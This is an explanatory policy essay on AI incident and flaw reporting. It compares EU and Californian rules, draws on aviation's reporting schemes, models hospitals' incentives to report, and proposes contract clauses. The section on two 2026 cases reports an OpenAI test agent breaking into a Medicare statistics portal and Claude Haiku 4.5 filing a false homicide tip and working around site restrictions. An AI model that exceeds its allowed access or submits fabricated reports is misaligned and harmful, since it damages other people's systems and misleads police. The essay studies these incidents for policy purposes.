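A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A triage flaw that seriously injured 60 patients would not count, because it involves none of these.

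The EU's definition is much closer to the incidents deployers see. It covers malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters in the case of the woman in Lyon because a nurse made the final decision.

| Case | EU, once the high-risk rules apply | California |
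|---|---|---|
| A triage error leads to lasting heart damage | Yes, though under device rules if the tool is a medical device | No |
| A nurse catches the triage error in time | Not as an incident, but perhaps as a risk | No |
| A credit model misreads one applicant's income and the bank refuses a loan | Probably not | No |
| A credit model unlawfully disadvantages an ethnic group | Yes | No |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Yes, by the lab under Article 55 | Yes |

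In the second row's near miss, Article 26 requires the hospital to tell the provider and the authority and to stop using the tool if it has reason to think that normal use endangers patients. This is sensible when the danger is serious, but a hospital that relies on the tool every night may be slow to conclude that one odd ranking amounts to a danger.

### Sharing reports between states

As more states pass such laws, each will hold confidential reports about the same few labs. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because it put its new AI office inside its Department of Financial Services.

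The proposal could help a small state that has no AI specialists. It could also let officials notice when two labs report the same weakness to different states. But the platform could include only the reports that states receive, so it would not include the missed heart attack. Hospitals would not be able to read the reports, so someone would still have to turn them into warnings that leave out the confidential details.

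### The Medicare portal

In two cases from 2026, the lab knew about a problem but the affected organisation did not. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

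The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effects "relatively minor".

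OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox.

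OpenAI's explanation is partly reasonable, since a false alarm would also have wasted the government's time. But OpenAI could have warned Services Australia about the vulnerability before it finished investigating. Until the agency heard about it, anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it.

The choice of mailbox is easier to defend, because Services Australia set it up for reports of security weaknesses and security researchers are supposed to use such addresses. But OpenAI was reporting its own agent's break-in, so it should have phoned as well. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. A hospital that relies on a public inbox could lose as much time.

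### The false tip

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out.

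Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. It thought Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic disclosed other incidents at the same time and described most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Persistence doesn't explain the tip very well, because nothing was blocking Claude.

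The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, stopped the automated test and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

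The two delays were almost equally long, but for different reasons. The last two rows of the table show how long each would have been under a deadline that started when the lab discovered the problem.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| From event to discovery | 54 days | 72 days |
| From discovery to warning | 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |
| Total with a 15-day deadline | 69 days | 81 days |
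| Total with a 72-hour deadline | 57 days | 75 days |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days for the Medicare case, apparently because it counts from the American date of the breach. Either way, even New York's deadline would have left each organisation uninformed for about two months or more. A lab can shorten that period only by checking sooner what its agents have done, or by giving them less access to other people's systems.

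The state deadlines would probably not have applied anyway. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover OpenAI's wiki and Hugging Face incidents. The Medicare breach and the false tip caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so they seem even further from meeting California's definition. The state laws also direct reports to government agencies rather than to the organisation affected.

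OpenAI has argued that the AI industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is true, but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owner that the company's agent broke in. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asked for the company's internal rules on when it must inform affected parties and the government. Publishing such rules would at least let a hospital or police force know what to expect.

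### What aviation learned

Aviation has used both compulsory and voluntary reporting for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

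The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes, and generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days. NASA has received more than two million reports. Airlines must still notify federal investigators of crashes and certain serious incidents.

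In 2001 Denmark required aviation staff to report certain safety problems, and promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, presumably because controllers reported a larger share of problems. Denmark introduced the duty and the protections together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed, but they do show that a legal duty doesn't necessarily discourage people from reporting.

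Without such protection, firms may disclose as little as possible in their reports. A software firm that might face a fine or a lawsuit over the Lyon case has good reason to let its lawyers write the report and to emphasise the nurse's role. The Commission's template for Article 55 reports states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little but doesn't grant immunity. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which should make labs more candid but also keeps the details from hospitals.

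Aviation's exchange of immunity for reports would not suit AI labs as well. A pilot who reports a mistake is one person, often has no other way to tell the whole industry, and is usually on board when things go wrong. Giving immunity to a lab, which is a large company, could let it escape responsibility for a failure it should have prevented. It would be safer to offer immunity to individual nurses, bank clerks and engineers, and only for near misses and honest mistakes.

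The case for mandatory reporting is stronger for serious harm and break-ins. OpenAI's handling of the wiki incident suggests that a lab may keep an embarrassing event to itself when it can, and neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police had noticed anything wrong until the lab told them. A law for such events could require the lab to warn the affected organisation directly, with a short message first and a full explanation later. The nurse who catches a bad triage ranking needs a scheme more like NASA's, run by a body that can't punish her or her hospital and that passes what it learns to the lab.

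## Why a company reports a flaw or stays silent

Where no law requires a report, a company has to decide whether making one is worth the trouble. Suppose it thinks only of its own money. Let $b$ be the loss it would avoid if the lab fixed the flaw, $q$ the chance that its report brings the fix, and $r$ any reward. Let $c$ be the cost of staff time, $p$ the chance that reporting leads to a lawsuit or a scandal, and $L$ the cost of that. The company gains by reporting if

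$$qb + r > c + pL.$$

### Fifty hospitals with one flaw

Here are some invented figures for a hospital whose prescribing assistant misses allergies. A fix would save the hospital $40,000, and its report has a 30% chance of bringing one. The lab offers no reward. Testing the flaw and writing it up would take $5,000 of staff time. The hospital's lawyers see a 2% chance of a lawsuit or scandal that would cost $1 million. In dollars, the hospital's expected gain from reporting is

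$$0.3 \times 40{,}000 - 5{,}000 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = -13{,}000.$$

Given these figures, the hospital stays silent. But if 50 hospitals, including this one, have the same flaw and each would save the same amount from a fix, the report would save them an expected total of $600,000.

| Change to the figures | Hospital's expected gain |
|---|---|
| None | −$13,000 |
| Staff time costs half as much | −$10,500 |
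| The lab pays $7,500, the top reward in OpenAI's safety bounty | −$5,500 |
| The chance of a lawsuit or scandal falls to 0.5% | $2,000 |
| The chance of a fix rises to 70% | $3,000 |

Whether the hospital gains or loses by reporting depends heavily on the cost of a lawsuit or scandal, which is the hardest figure to estimate. With the other figures unchanged, the hospital would gain by reporting if that cost were below $350,000. At $5 million, even a 0.5% chance of a lawsuit or scandal would be enough to keep the hospital from reporting. The calculation also counts a small chance of a huge loss only at its average cost, which understates the risk for a small clinic that a $1 million loss would bankrupt.

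Staying silent also carries legal risk. A hospital that knew about the flaw and told nobody could face a worse lawsuit if a second patient reacts. Its lawyers should therefore count only the legal risk that reporting adds compared with staying silent. That difference may be close to zero or even negative.

Two other conclusions don't depend on the figures. The hospital doesn't count what the other 49 hospitals would save, so it will sometimes stay silent when the group would want it to report. And a hospital that has already added its own allergy check would gain almost nothing from the lab's fix, so without a reward, even a small cost could stop it from reporting. Fortunately, many doctors and nurses also care about other hospitals' patients, which the formula leaves out.

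### Waiting for someone else

The 30% chance of a fix assumes that nobody else reports. Suppose instead that each of the other 49 hospitals has a 10% chance of reporting, and that each report independently has a 30% chance of bringing a fix. The chance that this hospital's report makes the difference is then only

$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.1 \times 0.3)^{49} \approx 0.067.$$

The report is now worth about $2,700 to the hospital instead of $12,000. Even with the lower legal risk in the table, the hospital would lose about $7,300 by reporting. If all 50 hospitals reason this way, none of them reports. But if the lab takes a flaw seriously only after several similar reports, each extra report might be worth more.

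Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that free riding can prevent firms from sharing security information even when sharing costs nothing. In their model, each of two firms is less likely to suffer a breach when it spends more on security or when the other firm shares more of what it learns. In one example, the firms would spend 10 and 8 units if neither shared. If an information-sharing organization makes one firm share a quarter of its information and the other share half, they spend only about 6.9 and 6.3 units and are as safe as they were without sharing. They would do better to spend more, about 14.9 units in total, but each firm ignores how much its spending helps the other.

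The gains disappear when each firm can choose how much to share. If one firm shares more, the second can rely on that information and cut its own security work. The second firm then has less to share in return, which leaves the first worse off. Gordon and colleagues conclude that both firms would share nothing.

This applies more to hospitals that warn one another than to a hospital that reports to a lab, because the lab's fix can reach all its customers, including those that do no testing. But a hospital could cut back its own testing if it expected its neighbours to send warnings.

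The paper also proposes that the sharing body charge each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed amount equal to the losses it would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the ideal sum. A hospital that kept quiet about the allergy flaw would then pay when another hospital's patient was hurt. In theory this gives members the right incentives, but the body would need to know every member's losses and risks, and few hospitals seem likely to sign up. Gordon and colleagues mention subsidies, government-backed insurance and regulation as alternatives. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

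### When rivals share anyway

Competition can make companies more reluctant to share information. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) reports that cyber insurers asked why established companies would give up an advantage by sharing information with newcomers.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found conditions in which tougher competition leads rivals to share more. In their model, two firms with similar products decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. When one firm shares, customers become more confident in the other firm's product. The other firm can then charge more, which puts less pressure on the first to cut its own price. This benefit is larger when the products are more similar. Larger firms also gain more because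 they sell more. The firms share only some of their information because it can leak and drive customers away.

The result depends on the assumption that sharing makes customers more willing to buy from the other firm. If sharing makes them less willing, the two firms share nothing.

Frontier labs fit the model fairly well, because they are a few large companies with similar products, and a disaster involving one model could frighten customers away from all of them. The exchange of jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum is consistent with this. But a bank choosing between two labs might see one lab's published flaws as a reason to buy from the other, which would give the first lab a reason to keep quiet.

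Companies that report flaws also risk leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose write that the security firm NGSS cut ties with CERT in 2003 after accusing it of passing vulnerability details to outsiders who might be competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

### Whether legal protection changed behaviour

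Most of the evidence on why companies report flaws comes from outside AI. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the barriers to reporting cybersecurity and medical incidents, but that barriers specific to AI "remain underexplored". The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cyber threat information, gives some idea of how companies respond when sharing carries less legal risk.

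The Act led to a free federal service, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which organisations exchange technical warnings by computer. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that the service had 104 participants in 2016, 304 in 2020 and 105 in 2024. The legal protection was in force throughout, so it can't explain both the rise and the fall. The inspector general criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. Some of those who left may have kept sharing in other ways, such as through an ISAC.

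In 2024 a single private company supplied 89% of the warnings in the collection open to all participants. That company is a cybersecurity platform that passes on data from its own customers. This suggests to me that the cost of staff time matters a great deal,

 because those customers can contribute without writing reports themselves. A firm that sells prescribing assistants could do something similar by testing flaws that its hospitals notice and sending the results to the lab.

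*Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, is more favourable to the Act. It concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing, and noted that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share before the Act. But GAO did not separate the effect of the new tools from that of the legal protection.

The Act's lapse in autumn 2025 was a more direct test. The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) reported that Nick Andersen of CISA said sharing was "holding steady" about a month into the lapse. He was urging Congress to renew the law, so he had little reason to play down the damage, though he credited CISA's reputation for the continued sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also judged that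 the effect on sharing appeared limited.

The six-week lapse may have been too short to show much. Senators had also proposed to protect companies retroactively, so some companies may have expected the lapse not to matter. Schwartz, who runs the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said that before 2015 legal reviews took so long that the information was often out of date when it arrived. Inside Cybersecurity quoted him as saying that lawyers were "slowly being reinserted" into the process during the lapse. The protection may therefore help mainly by letting staff share without asking a lawyer each time, and companies might take months to lose that habit.

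### Access, influence and goodwill

Some companies can gain more from reporting than a fix or a bounty. Penda Health got computing credits and technical advice from OpenAI, and Glasswing's partners got access to a model that was closed to the public. Customers who objected to Anthropic's data-retention rule helped shape the alternative. A community clinic that buys a finished assistant from a software firm can expect much less influence.

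Regulators can also give companies a reason to report flaws. New York's Department of Financial Services has recommended that the firms it regulates review whether they need to find and fix vulnerabilities faster, according to Mondaq. A bank that takes this advice may press its suppliers for fixes, which usually means telling them what is wrong. Because the recommendation concerns software vulnerabilities, it would not give the bank the same reason to report bad financial advice from a chatbot.

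Insurance should in theory encourage reporting, because a company insured against lawsuits has less to fear from one. But insurers also want to limit claims. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes how cyber insurers and lawyers increasingly influence the technical staff who respond to a breach. The work of these staff should also help others avoid similar attacks. Lawyers have a leading role partly because of their supposed ability to keep the findings confidential, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). An insured hospital would be wise to ask before an incident whether its policy lets it tell a lab or another hospital what went wrong.

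A customer may also worry that a lab will offer less early access or technical help after an embarrassing report. Common Sense Media's institute, which the OpenAI Foundation helps fund, still called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". But the institute's reputation depends on its willingness to criticise, whereas a hospital that relies on a lab's help has less to gain from a public complaint. A private report is less likely to cause offence, and a lab that punished customers for private reports would soon learn of fewer flaws.

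### What the lab gains by responding

The lab has costs too, because somebody has to read each report, try to reproduce the failure and decide whether the model caused it. If this costs $100 a report and one report in 50 leads to a worthwhile fix (both figures are invented), the lab spends $5,000 on reviewing reports for every flaw it fixes.

Better reports reduce that cost. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it, and the user's location, because laws differ by place. A good report takes the hospital more work, but it also raises the chance of a fix. When a fix is worth $40,000 to the hospital, another $2,000 of testing pays for itself if it raises that chance by more than five percentage points.

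Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that knowing whether the reporter has published the flaw, or is about to, is critical for deciding what to handle first. Only two of the 12 reporting systems in the survey asked about it. A reporter who plans to publish therefore has some leverage. People already post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and a lab that ignores private reports gives them another reason to do so.

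Labs also have commercial reasons to fix some flaws first. OpenAI started to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, when the problem was obvious to users and embarrassing to the company. Programmers who disliked a worse version of Claude Code could switch to a competitor, but a rare prescribing error costs a lab few sales. Fixing widespread problems first can also be good for safety, since they may harm more people. No lab can fix everything at once, and in August 2026 Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" of the vulnerabilities that AI finds. But a lab that ranks flaws by the number of complaints will put many severe but rare ones too low.

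Those who report flaws also need to hear what happened to their reports. OpenAI published which recommendations from its gpt-oss reviewers it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reporting systems often don't make clear whether recipients will publish a report or share it with others, which may discourage people from using them.

The hospital may stop reporting flaws if the lab doesn't reply. Suppose it bases its 30% estimate on ten earlier reports, three of which led to fixes. If it hears nothing about the next five, it may lower its estimate to three in 15, or 20%. With the lower legal risk, its expected gain of $2,000 then becomes a loss of $2,000. The lab may have fixed some of those five flaws without telling the hospital, and so discouraged a useful reporter.

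### Clauses that would help

Contracts can change several of these figures. During the 2025 lapse, DarrowEverett's *With Expiration of CISA 2015, Cyber Threat Sharing Faces New Risks*, a law firm's guide, advised companies to rely on structured agreements, including nondisclosure agreements, when they shared threat intelligence. That is reasonable advice for protecting secrets, but the dispute over Glasswing showed that confidentiality terms can also stop a customer from warning others. A contract could protect the reporter's identity and still allow the warning. For example:

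> The customer may describe a flaw in the model to other customers, regulators and sector bodies once it has told the supplier. It will leave out personal data and withhold working details of any attack for 90 days or until the flaw is fixed, whichever comes first. The supplier will acknowledge each report within five working days and state within 30 days whether it could reproduce the flaw. It will tell all affected customers which model version contains the fix. It will not name the reporting customer without consent, or reduce that customer's access because of an honest report.

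| Clause | How it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Right to warn others | Other customers can protect themselves before the lab acts | A careless warning may help attackers |
| Response deadline | The lab is less likely to forget a report | The lab can meet it without fixing anything |
| Notice of fixes | Customers know when to retest, and whether reporting worked | It may show attackers what to try on older versions |
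| Confidentiality for the reporter | A scandal is less likely | Others may guess who reported an unusual flaw |
| No loss of access | Customers have less to fear from the lab | The lab's reasons for refusing early access are hard to prove |

Several modest improvements together may make reporting worthwhile when one alone would not. If the response deadline raised the hospital's chance of getting a fix from 30% to 50%, the hospital would still have an expected loss of $5,000 from reporting. If confidentiality instead halved the chance of a lawsuit or scandal to 1%, the expected loss would be $3,000. With both changes, the hospital would have an expected gain of $5,000.

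The right to warn others would probably do the most good, but mainly for organisations outside the negotiation. A hospital's lawyers may therefore give it up in return for a lower price. A trade association or regulator could prevent this by including the right in a standard contract. Even then, the hospital would need to leave information about real patients out of its warning, because a contract can't stop a patient from suing.

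A hospital that buys its AI assistant from a software firm needs similar terms in the firm's contract with the lab. Otherwise, the firm can promise the hospital an answer within 30 days but cannot make the lab provide one.
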